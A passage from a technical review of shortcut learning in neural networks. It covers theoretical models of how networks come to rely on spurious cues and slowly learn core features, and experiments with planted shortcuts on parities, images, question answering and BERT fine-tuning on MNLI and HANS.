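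Turning towards the teacher also does little to improve the student's accuracy on conflicting examples. According to the paper's formulas, the student's final outputs in the positive cluster average 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.36, so only between 1% and 1.5% of them are negative, although 10% of the labels are. The student therefore gets only about one conflicting example in eight right. The cluster centres are so far apart, compared with the spread within each cluster, that even a slight tilt towards the shift vector has a large effect on the outputs. In this model, the shortcut's share of the weights falls much more than its influence on predictions.

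The paper's other main result concerns subgroups. If the two clusters have slightly different teachers, the student can be more accurate on one cluster than on the other, and this preference can reverse during training. In one example, the larger cluster has 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, and the smaller one has a variance of 0.5. The preference goes through three phases:

| Phase | Favoured cluster | Reason |
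|---|---|---|
| First | Larger | Its labels are more one-sided, so the shortcut works better on it |
| Second | Smaller | Its inputs vary more, so the student learns its rule faster |
| Third | Larger | Its share of the data times its standard deviation is larger (0.24 against 0.18) |

Measuring the student only near the start and at the end of training would show the same preference both times and miss the two reversals in between.

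Jain and colleagues found similar reversals in a two-layer ReLU network trained to detect whether a handwritten digit had been rotated. The two groups were the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. When half of each group was rotated, the network's preference reversed once. When 30% of one group and 70% of the other were rotated, it reversed twice, as the theory predicts. In CIFAR10 photographs, changing the relative size of two groups had almost no effect until near the end of training. So the preference can also change in nonlinear models. However, these experiments compare groups and do not measure how much a network relies on a particular cue.

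### How long the core feature takes to catch up

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, with a fixed alignment rate $q$, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of $\gamma^*=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Training still strengthens the core feature at that point, so it can keep growing. To estimate how long this growth takes, they reduce the network to a single neuron with one weight for the shortcut and one for the core feature, and assume that the neuron's output weight is as large as its shortcut weight.

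In this reduced model, the shortcut weight settles at $\sqrt{\gamma^*}$. If the core weight is still tiny, it then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R(q)=2q(1-q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The factor $2q(1-q)$ comes from the reduced gradient described in the previous section. The logarithm is the square of the neuron's output weight. A stronger shortcut increases that weight, which slightly speeds up learning of the core feature, but not nearly enough to make up for the smaller gradient.

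The core weight catches up with the shortcut weight after a time

$$\tau^*=\frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{R(q)},$$

where $w_0$ is the core weight at the moment when the shortcut settles. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $w_0=0.01$, the formula gives:

| Conflicting examples | Shortcut weight at rest | Growth rate of core weight | Crossing time |
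|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.48 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 2.14 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 2.63 | 0.014 | 404 |

The neuron gets conflicting examples wrong until the crossing and right afterwards. Learning the shortcut, also from a weight of 0.01, takes roughly 11 to 13 units in all three cases. The share of conflicting examples therefore has little effect on how soon the neuron learns the shortcut, but a large effect on how long the shortcut lasts. After 50 units of training, a network with 10% conflicting examples would be past the crossing, but one with 1% would not.

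The starting weight matters less, because the crossing time varies with its logarithm. Making the weight ten times smaller delays the crossing by about 6 units when 10% of examples are conflicting, but by about 167 units when 0.1% are.

These times are more useful for comparing alignment rates than for predicting when a real network will switch. The lemma ignores the core weight's effect on the margins until the two weights are equal, which shifts the crossing by a bounded amount. A more serious problem is that one neuron carries both features. In the paper's simulations of full networks, neurons with a large core weight have a small shortcut weight and vice versa, so the core feature catches up in different neurons from the shortcut.

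The paper's ten-neuron simulation with 10% conflicting examples also does not show the crossing, because the core feature stays suppressed while the shortcut keeps growing slowly throughout the plotted run. Several neurons pick up the core feature only when conflicting examples are more common, and they do so around step 500. The shortcut weights then rise, fall and level off without disappearing. In separate simulations with 50 neurons, networks with enough conflicting examples eventually classify both groups perfectly.

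The paper suggests that the shortcut weights fall because they overshoot their resting point. This is doubtful because, by the paper's own lemma, the shortcut weight in the reduced model approaches that point steadily and never passes it. The same equations offer another explanation. As the core weight grows, the network becomes confident about aligned examples, and they stop pushing the shortcut weight up. The network is still uncertain about conflicting examples, so they keep pushing the weight down.

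### Weights that outlast their effect on predictions

Qiu and colleagues ask what happens to the shortcut once the core feature is well established. They assume that the network has split into two parts, one for each feature. The core part contributes $\gamma_c$ to the margin of every example. The shortcut part adds $\gamma_s$ on aligned examples and subtracts it on conflicting ones. With $\phi(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ for the probability that a margin $m$ gives the correct label, the average loss is, up to a constant factor,

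$$L=-q\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-q)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s).$$

For any given core margin there is one shortcut margin that minimises this loss. It is where the two groups' pulls on the shortcut cancel:

$$\frac{q}{1+e^{\gamma_c+\gamma_s}}=\frac{1-q}{1+e^{\gamma_c-\gamma_s}}.$$

At $q=0.9$, solving this equation gives:

| Core margin $\gamma_c$ | Best shortcut margin $\gamma_s$ | Margin on conflicting examples | Probability of correct label on conflicting examples |
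|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 2.88 | 0.95 |
| Very large | 1.10 | Very large | Almost 1 |

The shortcut margin falls to exactly half its starting value, whatever $q$ is, and then stops falling. When $\gamma_c$ is very large, the 1s in the denominators become negligible and the equation reduces to $\gamma_s=\tfrac12\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The predictions change much more than the margin does. The model starts to classify conflicting examples correctly when the core margin passes about 1.42, and by the end the predicted label no longer depends on the shortcut.

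Qiu and colleagues say instead that the best shortcut margin goes to zero as the core margin goes to infinity. This does not follow from their formula, because with an infinite core margin the loss is zero for every finite shortcut margin, so zero is no better than any other finite value. Their numerical results fit the limit of one half better. They treat a core margin of 15 as about the most that training can reach in practice, and there the equation still gives a shortcut margin of 1.10 for $q=0.9$. They also conclude that the shortcut's weights tend to settle at significant values when the correlation is strong, even if the network is confident about the core feature.

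The argument assumes that the shortcut part is always at its best value for the current core margin. In a real run it would probably lag behind. As the core margin grows, all the gradients shrink, including the one that reduces the shortcut part, so the shortcut part may stop shrinking between 2.20 and 1.10. Without a penalty on large weights, 1.10 is then a lower limit on the shortcut part.

This limit is compatible with the linear classifier of Jain and colleagues. In both models, the shortcut's share of the output shrinks because the core feature grows, and some of the shortcut remains. With logistic loss and a core feature that fits every label, the core margin can grow until it outweighs the shortcut on every example. But the linear classifier uses squared loss, which penalises margins above 1, so the core feature stops growing while the shortcut still determines the prediction on most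 conflicting examples.

A leftover shortcut margin could still matter for unusual inputs. If a bird is half hidden, for example, the core part might contribute only 1 to the margin instead of its usual 10. A conflicting background that subtracts 1.1 would then change the answer.

In experiments on parities, Qiu and colleagues found that the shortcut's persistence depends on $q$. When $q$ was high, the shortcut remained easy to read out of the network after long training, and the weights that carried it stayed large, even with regularisation. When $q$ was around 0.6, the shortcut became harder to read out and its weights shrank as the network learned the core feature. The formula explains part of this difference, because at $q=0.6$ the shortcut margin starts at only 0.41 and falls to 0.20. But it predicts the same proportional decline in both cases, so it does not explain why the shortcut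 seems to fade from one network but not the other.

The paper also shows how the shortcut can use up some of the network's capacity. Under certain conditions on the sizes of the weights, a neuron that has learned the shortcut gets no gradient towards the core feature. In a large network other neurons can learn it, but a small network might not have enough of them left. In the paper's experiments, networks of 100 neurons eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at $q=0.99$.

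### Batch size and noise

The theories so far leave out the batch size, or use batches so large that their noise has little effect. In the evolutionary game of Li and colleagues, this noise can decide whether the training examples end up following the core strategy or the shortcut strategy. An example's payoff is the reduction in its own loss after an update. The payoffs depend on how well trained each part of the network already is, and on how much the two parts interfere with each other. With moderate interference (0.5 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1), an untrained core part and a slightly trained shortcut part (0.2), they are:

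| | Update trains the core part | Update trains the shortcut part |
|---|---|---|
| Example follows core strategy | 1.1 | −0.55 |
| Example follows shortcut strategy | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The payoff is highest when all examples follow the core strategy, but the shortcut strategy is safer. If half of the examples follow each one, the average payoff is 0.275 for the core strategy and 0.6 for the shortcut strategy. In full-batch training, every update averages over the whole dataset, so the core strategy spreads only if about two thirds of the examples already follow it. With small batches, a few core examples can end up in the same batch by chance. Their payoff is then 1.1, compared with 0.8 for shortcut examples grouped together, and the core strategy can spread from there.

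The paper's two theorems turn this into long-run predictions. Examples also switch strategy at random with a small probability. As that probability goes to zero, every example ends up following the shortcut strategy under full-batch training, or the core strategy under mini-batch training on a large enough dataset.

The mini-batch theorem requires the core strategy to already have a higher payoff than the shortcut strategy when everyone follows it. The proof of the full-batch theorem requires that the shortcut part not get too far ahead of the core part, so the theorem does not cover a network that has already learned the shortcut thoroughly. If the shortcut part were at 0.8 in the example above, its examples would have little loss left to reduce, and in an even split the core strategy would have the higher payoff (0.35 against 0.15).

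Both theorems also describe the limit of infinitely long training. Li and colleagues note that a real network may not reach that limit, because it can memorise noise and because heavy early reliance on the shortcut is hard to reverse. They model this with a second set of equations in which learning slows over time, and slows faster when the data are noisier. In one simulation, the shortcut part starts at 0.4 and the core part at 0.02. The core part overtakes the shortcut part when the data contain little noise, but with more noise, learning slows before it can.

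Their experiments use coloured digits with $q=0.9$, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour accounts for 25% of the variance in the images and the digit group for 17%. In the training curves, the network learns colour quickly and the digit group becomes dominant later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the bias towards colour, although the noise was unrelated to the label. A plausible reason is that noise makes each image easier to memorise, so the network can classify the conflicting examples correctly with less reliance on the digit's shape.

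Two networks, one trained on full batches and the other on batches of 128, were compared once both fitted the training set perfectly. The comparison used the direction in which each image would change the network's weights. These directions separated the images by colour after full-batch training and by digit group after mini-batch training.

The accuracies differ much less. On test images with the same correlation as the training set, the full-batch network reached 97.10% and the mini-batch network 98.06%. About 10% of those images should be conflicting. Even if every error fell on a conflicting image, the full-batch network would get about 71% of them right and the mini-batch network about 81%, so both had learned a good deal about the digits. Small batches seem to help, but the result is far from the all-or-nothing outcome of the theorems.

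Li and colleagues' theory assumes that a network has separate core and shortcut parts. As evidence, they retrained the last layer of a trained network to predict either digit group or colour, and found that three of its 32 neurons carried the digit group and a different one carried colour. Some of this sparseness comes from their retraining method, which penalised the use of many neurons. The evidence is also from the end of training, while the theory assumes the parts are separate near the beginning.

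### Do large margins explain late reliance?

If every training example is new, only the core feature can reliably fix the errors on conflicting examples. If the training set is fixed, the model can instead memorise those examples. Puli and colleagues studied this possibility in a linear model. Each input has 300 numbers: the shortcut multiplied by 10, the core feature, and 298 random values. The core feature always equals the label, and $q=0.9$.

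They trained the model on 1,000 examples with logistic loss. After 50,000 epochs it classified the whole training set correctly, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$. On a test set in which only 10% of the examples were aligned, its accuracy was below 40%, with about 90% on aligned examples and 30% on conflicting ones. It had used the shortcut to classify the aligned training examples and the random values to memorise the conflicting ones.

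Their explanation is that logistic loss favours large margins. The loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. If a linear model can separate the classes, the direction of its weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

A rough calculation shows why that solution can favour the shortcut. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, so the weights have a squared size of 1. If the shortcut is scaled up by a factor $B$, a weight of only $1/B$ gives every aligned example a margin of 1 and every conflicting example a margin of $-1$. Each of the $k$ conflicting examples then needs an extra 2, which the model can get from the example's own random values. With $d$ random values per example, the squared size of the weights is about

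$$\frac{1}{B^2}+\frac{4k}{d}.$$

For $B=10$, $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, this is 0.05, a twentieth of what the core feature needs. Memorising the conflicting examples also disturbs the margins of the aligned ones, so the model needs somewhat larger weights than this, but still far smaller than the core feature needs. Puli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when $B$ is large enough and $d$ is large enough compared with $k$. In such cases longer training does not help, because it only brings the model closer to that solution.

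It is less clear that this explains the paper's own experiment. With about 100 conflicting examples and 300 inputs, the rough penalty for memorising is above 1, so the penalty for using the core feature should be smaller. The theorem requires $d$ to be larger than $k\log(3n)$ times an unspecified constant, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and here $k\log(3n)$ is about 800. Gradient descent can approach the max-margin direction extremely slowly, so the model may still be approaching it even after 50,000 epochs.

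As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that favour equal margins. In their dataset, if there are more examples than input dimensions, the only linear classifier that gives every example the same margin uses the core feature alone. Their losses therefore stop rewarding a margin once it passes a threshold and penalise further growth.

Lim and colleagues reply that the preference for large margins cannot be the only cause. They penalize the size of the network's outputs, which discourages large margins, and prove that as the penalty gets stronger, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one squared loss would produce. Squared loss does not reward ever larger margins, but as the previous section described, it still gives more weight to the large clusters of aligned examples if there is variance within the clusters. A small ReLU network behaved the same way on four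 clusters in a plane. With logistic loss, a strong penalty moved the boundary to about where squared loss puts it, and the penalty had no effect with squared loss.

Both papers can be right, because their data differ. In Puli and colleagues' dataset, the core feature is a single number that equals the label exactly. A weight of 1 on that number brings the squared loss to zero, and when there are more examples than inputs, no other weights do. A strong enough penalty would therefore remove reliance on the shortcut. In Lim and colleagues' data, the examples vary within each cluster, so no linear function fits all the labels exactly, and the best fit favours the larger clusters.

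Real images are probably closer to the second case, since no single pixel or simple combination of pixels equals the label. Jain and colleagues' student model is also an example of the second case. It trains with squared loss and cannot memorise, so neither large margins nor memorised noise can explain why it still gets most conflicting examples wrong.

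## Experiments with planted shortcuts

The theories above depend on how often a cue matches the label and how hard the cue is to learn compared with the core feature. Nobody knows either exactly for an ordinary dataset. But researchers who plant a shortcut themselves know which examples conflict with it, and they can vary the alignment rate $q$ or the shortcut's difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

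Researchers can plant a shortcut by adding something to the inputs, such as a patch in the corner of an image, or by selecting examples in which an existing cue matches the label. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with chest X-rays in *Stable but Wrong*. In the training images of enlarged hearts, the rays always passed through the patient from front to back, and in the normal images they always passed from back to front. The trained network correctly classified 98.2% of the test images that kept this pattern and 39.6% of those that broke it.

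Those figures describe a network after training. To see how a shortcut's influence changes, researchers have to repeat the measurement during training, as Qiu and colleagues did.

### Two features measured after every epoch

Their main experiments use the parity task from the theory, with a shortcut made of $s$ input values and a core feature made of $c$ others. They trained two-layer networks with 100 neurons on batches of 64 new examples, so the networks could not memorise the training examples.

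After every epoch of 10,000 examples, the researchers measured the network's reliance on and encoding of both the core feature and the shortcut. Reliance is measured as the correlation between the network's predictions and a feature. For instance, a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature means that the network gets 97.5% of balanced test examples right.

In a typical parity run with $s=4$, $c=10$ and $q=0.9$, the predictions soon follow the shortcut almost completely. The network learns the core feature later, and its predictions then come to depend mainly on that feature.

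How much a shortcut delays learning of the core feature depends on both $q$ and the shortcut's difficulty. Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs until the core correlation reached 0.95. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, as the theory predicts, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature could slow learning substantially. The delay changed little as $q$ rose to about 0.8, then grew quickly.

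The paper suggests two reasons for this apparent threshold. The shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain $q$, and a high $q$ makes it harder for the network to unlearn the shortcut. The first reason is doubtful for parities, because the theory puts that point only just above 0.5 when the shortcut is much simpler. There may be no real threshold at all. If the time to learn the core feature is inversely proportional to the factor $4q(1-q)$, it changes as follows:

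| Alignment rate $q$ | Time compared with no correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 25 |

This is a smooth curve, but on a graph it would look flat at first and then steep.

With a limited dataset, a delay in learning the core feature can become permanent. When the networks trained repeatedly on the same 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. Presumably some networks memorised the conflicting examples before learning the core feature, and then had little left to learn from.

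### Neurons that stay with the shortcut

Qiu and colleagues also tracked the weights of individual neurons. Almost every neuron that learned the shortcut kept it. The core feature was learned by other neurons, whose weights on the shortcut's inputs had not risen sharply early in training. In a four-layer network, this separation held across layers, and neurons that had learned the core feature mostly used the output of similar neurons in the layer below.

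This helps explain how a network can rely less on a shortcut while still encoding it. The core neurons come to outweigh the shortcut neurons, which can remain much as they were. The parity networks in the previous section kept the shortcut when $q$ was high and partly lost it when $q$ was around 0.6. In both cases the shortcut stopped growing at about the time the core correlation overtook the shortcut correlation. The loss at low $q$ is unusual because the training data never changed, whereas networks are better known for forgetting one task when they train on another.

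The evidence for separate neurons is weaker in image networks, where it is harder to tell which inputs belong to which feature. The paper instead refits the last layer for each feature and compares the neurons that receive large weights. On Waterbirds it found 135 neurons for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in common. Two random selections of those sizes from the 1,622 neurons that were active before the refit would also share 6 on average, so the overlap does not show that training had sorted the neurons into two groups.

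Better evidence is that the features depend little on the six shared neurons. Without them, the refitted network's correlation with the bird fell from 0.83 to 0.78, and with the background from 0.83 to 0.82.

### A task without separate phases

Parities make the order of learning unusually clear, because a network gets almost no credit for learning part of one. To see what happens when partial learning helps, Qiu and colleagues used staircase functions. A staircase of degree $d$ is $+1$ if

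$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d\;\ge\;0$$

and $-1$ otherwise. For $d=3$, the result equals $x_1$ whenever $x_2$ is $+1$, and half of the time when $x_2$ is $-1$. A network that looks only at $x_1$ is therefore right 75% of the time, whereas for a parity of three values it would be right only 50% of the time. It can then improve step by step by learning the longer products.

In the main staircase experiment, the shortcut has degree 7, the core feature has degree 14 and $q$ is 0.9. The definition implies that the shortcut's first value matches the label 62.5% of the time and the core feature's first value 60.5% of the time. The core feature is much harder to learn completely, but its first value predicts the label almost as well as the shortcut's.

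The network therefore learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, starting with the short products of each. A higher $q$ still made it follow the shortcut more closely early in training, but there was no clear period in which it had learned only the shortcut.

Whether a network trained with a shortcut learns in separate phases thus depends on how much it can gain from a partly learned core feature. Object recognition is probably more like a staircase than a parity in this respect, since detecting a bird's shape or colour even roughly helps to classify it.

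### How far image datasets agree

Qiu and colleagues report that the learning curves on Waterbirds and Domino are similar to those on their artificial tasks. Each Domino image combines a picture from an easy task with one from a harder task. The core feature is whether the harder picture shows a truck or a car. The shortcut is which of two handwritten digits (0 or 1, or the harder 7 or 9) or which of two garments (a dress or a coat) the easy picture shows, with $q=0.95$.

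As with the staircases, an easier shortcut harmed the final result more. However, these runs do not show what happens after a network has learned the core feature thoroughly, because there are only 10,000 truck and car images and the core correlation stayed well below 0.9.

The order of learning also depended on the shortcut. With standard Domino images, reliance on the shortcut peaked early, as it did with parities. In a harder version, with cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and cars as the shortcut, the phases were much less distinct.

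Waterbirds is harder to compare because the result depends on pretraining. Networks trained from random weights never learned to recognize the birds. Pretrained networks can often detect the core feature from the start, and they relied less on the background throughout training. They were also much less sensitive to $q$ and, on Domino, to the shortcut's difficulty. A pretrained Waterbirds network mainly has to learn to use features it already has, so it shows no clear counterpart to the slow emergence of the core feature in the parity task.

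### Several shortcuts at once

Real data can contain more than one shortcut. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but different pretraining. Several shortcuts each gave the right answer to every training question, so $q=1$ for each shortcut. The test questions included sets for which only one shortcut gave the right answer.

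For questions whose answer is a passage in a text, the shortcuts were to look in the first sentence, to look in the sentence sharing the longest run of words with the question, or to pick the only name or entity of the right type. Scores on questions that only the first-sentence shortcut could answer rose sharply within a few hundred updates and stayed the highest throughout training. The models also did better when one of the other shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

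In multiple-choice tasks, the models' preference between two shortcuts changed during training. One shortcut was to choose the option with the largest share of words from the text and question. The other was to choose an option containing a particular word that was more common in correct options, such as "and" in the RACE dataset. The models relied more on word overlap at first, but by the end they preferred the single word. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that transformers may already be able to recognise overlap because their attention mechanism compares words with each other, whereas learning which word is associated with correct answers in one dataset takes hundreds of updates.

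This is direct evidence that one shortcut can lose influence to another. Someone who measured only reliance on word overlap could mistake its decline for progress towards the core feature.

It also shows why one number cannot fully describe how easy a shortcut is. Shinoda and colleagues measured difficulty by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels when a model predicts each new portion of the data from the portions before it. For BERT on RACE, the single word was far easier by this measure, at 0.52 kilobits against 4.16 for overlap, yet overlap still had more influence at first. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages, word matching also had a shorter description length than the first-sentence rule for RoBERTa, although the model preferred the first sentence.

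A further experiment varied the share of conflicting examples. When the shortcut was easier to learn, a smaller share was enough to equalize scores on aligned and conflicting examples. This seems to contradict the parity results, where easier shortcuts did more harm, but the conflicting questions may be harder than the aligned ones. For example, a text with several names of the right type gives a model more wrong answers to choose from, so a gap in scores could remain even if the model no longer used the shortcut. In the parity task, the core feature is equally hard to compute on both kinds of example.

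The same problem makes comparing scores across the test sets risky. It is less likely to explain the reversal in multiple choice, because the questions stayed the same while the order of the scores changed.

### Adding a shortcut late and removing it

In the experiments described so far, the shortcut is present throughout training. Zhang and colleagues instead introduced one after the network had learned the task. They trained an image classifier on clean CIFAR-10 photographs for 30 epochs, then added a faint 4-by-4-pixel patch to the lower-right corner of every automobile image in the training set. After 10 to 50 epochs with the patch, they removed it and trained for another 20 epochs. The table gives accuracy on test images of automobiles without the patch, averaged over five runs.

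| Epochs with patch | Accuracy when patch removed | Accuracy after recovery | Epochs needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.3% ± 5.4 | 92.7% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 90.8% ± 5.4 | 91.7% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 90.0% ± 6.6 | 92.3% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 73.1% ± 12.9 | 89.1% | 1.0 |

Recovery means getting back to 95% of the accuracy before the patch was added. The first three rows are weak evidence about recovery, because accuracy had hardly fallen and one epoch is the shortest time the measure allows. The last row is more informative because fifty epochs with the patch had lowered accuracy considerably on average. One epoch without the patch, roughly 390 updates, reversed most of that loss.

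On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, recovery took about two to three epochs and did not increase steadily with the length of exposure. These figures are noisy because they come from only 50 test images of sports cars.

The test images have no patch, so they measure whether a network can recognise a car without it, but not whether the network would mistake a truck with a patch for a car. A network could therefore recover fully on this test and still encode the shortcut, as Qiu and colleagues' parity networks did.

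Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on school mathematics problems and multiplied the correct answer by 1.25 whenever the problem contained a term such as "percent" or "ratio". This made the model's behaviour depend on a cue for a limited time, although it is not a shortcut in the usual sense because the altered training answers were wrong.

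Accuracy on these problems fell from 67% to 11% after 1,000 updates and to about 6% after 3,000. Accuracy on the other problems fell only from 77% to about 70%. Another 5,000 updates with correct answers restored 94% to 96% of the lost accuracy, whether training with wrong answers had lasted 1,000 updates or 8,000.

Longer exposure did matter in one of their reinforcement learning experiments, in which a simulated robot learned to hop. Each update relies on estimates of whether an action was better or worse than expected, and the experimenters reversed these estimates 70% of the time. As before, this disturbance was not a shortcut. A fixed period of normal training restored 92% of the lost performance after 250,000 disturbed steps, but only 10% after a million. The results may differ from the image classifier's because the robot learns from its own attempts, so a badly damaged policy also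 produces poor data to recover from, while the classifier gets good examples as soon as normal training resumes.

All of these experiments start from a model that has already learned the correct behaviour. A network trained with the shortcut from the beginning would have to learn the core feature for the first time, so it may not recover as quickly as these models did.

### Which layers a shortcut changes

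A network may recover quickly because the shortcut has left most of its core features intact. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested where the damage occurs by training two copies of a network in parallel, one on clean images and the other on the same images with a shortcut. They also trained mixed networks, which took some blocks of layers from one copy at every step and trained the remaining blocks on the other copy's data.

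For CIFAR-10, the shortcut was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each photograph. In the clean data, the digit was random. In the stronger of two settings, 127 of every 128 images had a digit that matched the label, and some of the rest matched by chance, so $q\approx0.993$. This correlation raised the error of a pretrained ResNet-18, a common image network, from 4.3% to 25.3% on test images with random digits. With a fainter digit, the error was 11.3%, which fits the earlier finding that networks rely more on cues that are more visible.

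Tsoy and Konstantinov divide the added error among the blocks in two ways. "Encoding", in their sense, is how much a block adds by making the shortcut available to later blocks. "Forgetting" is how much it adds by making core features less useful than they are in the clean copy. For ResNet-18 with the clearly visible digit, the shares were:

| Block | Encoding of the shortcut | Forgetting of core features |
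|---|---|---|
| 1 (input) | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 19.3% |
| 6 (output layer) | 0.1% | 76.1% |

When only the output layer trains on images with the shortcut, using features from the clean copy, the error hardly rises. Training the output layer on clean data with features from the shortcut copy removes about three quarters of the added error. The error would then be about 9% instead of 25.3%. Most of what the paper calls forgetting is therefore a failure to use core features that the network still has.

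The pattern was similar for other networks and datasets, with the output layer accounting for 67% to 88% of the forgetting when the correlation was very strong. The location of the shortcut varied more. The networks encoded the digit fairly early, but in CelebA, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, they encoded gender mostly in the second-to-last block. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (2024) likewise found that the visual complexity of shortcuts in medical images was correlated with how deep in the network they appeared and how much the model relied on them.

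*Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, a 2025 workshop paper, used patches on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and also identified forgetting shortcut-free features as a key cause of the lost accuracy. Patches had a larger effect on deeper layers when they appeared on every image of a class rather than only some, and when they were limited to a single class. The automobile patch had both properties. If its effect was also concentrated in the deeper layers, that would help explain why one clean epoch was enough to undo it.

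These experiments measure forgetting by comparing two trained networks rather than by following one network through training. A feature counts as forgotten if it is less useful in the shortcut copy than in the clean one. The shortcut copy may have learned the feature and then lost it, or may never have learned it as well. Tsoy and Konstantinov write that the network first encodes the shortcut and then forgets core features, but their evidence concerns the order across layers. Only checkpoints from a single training run could show whether the same order holds over time.

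### How the design shapes the result

Planting a shortcut makes the two features easier to separate than they usually are. They depend on different input values in the parity and staircase tasks, and come from different pictures in Domino, so a neuron can specialise in one feature without losing any information about it. In a natural photograph, the colour of the feathers may help to identify both the bird and its habitat, so it is less clear what would count as a separate shortcut neuron. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real features may not be so distinct.

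The scale of difficulty is also specific to the task and the network. An experimenter can use degree to compare the difficulty of two parities, but not of a parity and a staircase, because learning time grows exponentially with degree for parities and only polynomially for staircases.

Changing a network's architecture can change which feature it relies on. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU activation function with functions whose shape they optimised for a particular dataset. Networks with differently shaped functions learned different features of the same images. An early preference for a planted cue therefore depends on both the cue and the network, and a different architecture could reverse the order in which the features are learned.

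## Measurements at successive checkpoints on real language data

Shortcuts in ordinary language datasets arise by accident, so researchers cannot set the alignment rate or choose how hard the cue is to learn. They can still save checkpoints during training and test each one. Most of this work uses BERT and natural language inference because the HANS pairs provide a ready-made test of reliance on word overlap.

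### HANS accuracy over long fine-tuning

BERT first learns general patterns of language from unlabelled text (pretraining), and researchers then train it further on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). Three or four epochs of fine-tuning are usually enough for MNLI. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) continued for 20 epochs and tested BERT after each one. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off around epoch 3, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about epoch 10.

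With the longer fine-tuning, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work by another team. Its MNLI accuracy was almost the same (84.5% and 84.0%). A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so BERT still relied heavily on overlap. If it classified nearly all of the aligned pairs correctly, it was right on only about a quarter of the conflicting ones.

Tu and colleagues also tracked conflicting examples within MNLI, using non-entailed pairs with at least 80% word overlap. The training loss on these pairs fell more slowly than the average loss and took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind kept improving until about epoch 10, while average accuracy stopped improving around epoch 5. Memorisation alone could explain the fall in training loss but not the improvement on new pairs, so BERT learned something general from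 the conflicting examples. The theories predict this if the core feature keeps growing after the model has learned the shortcut.

The gain was smaller on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The shortcut is to treat questions with the same words as equivalent, and the challenge set, PAWS, contains questions in which swapped words change the meaning. BERT's score on PAWS also rose with longer fine-tuning, but only to 36.1%. Models fine-tuned directly on challenge examples quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex. The core feature seems harder to learn in PAWS. In the parity experiments, a more difficult core feature also took longer to emerge.

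### How much one run can show

Individual runs can differ greatly from the average. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times for three epochs, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Every run reached between 83.6% and 84.8% accuracy on MNLI, but accuracy on the conflicting HANS pairs that test the most general form of overlap ranged from 5% to 55%.

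*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these 100 models, in which Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did well on the overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss in between. A model with a low score after three epochs may therefore have reached a different solution from the better models, and more training would not necessarily move it to theirs.

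The HANS score also fluctuates within a run. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, followed ten BERT runs and found a smooth curve for MNLI but large swings for HANS. They trace the swings to similarities between the test examples. If $c_i$ is 1 when the model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the variance of its accuracy on $N$ examples is

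$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(c_i,c_j)\Big).$$

HANS pairs come from templates, so a small change in the model can flip many answers at once, which makes the covariances between answers large. The standard deviation of the score would be 0.3 percentage points if the 30,000 answers were independent coin tosses, and 9 points if all the answers within each of HANS's 30 sentence types flipped together.

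A jump between two neighbouring checkpoints of one run is therefore weak evidence that reliance on a shortcut has changed. Tu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they averaged over five runs and the rise lasted several epochs.

### How probing works

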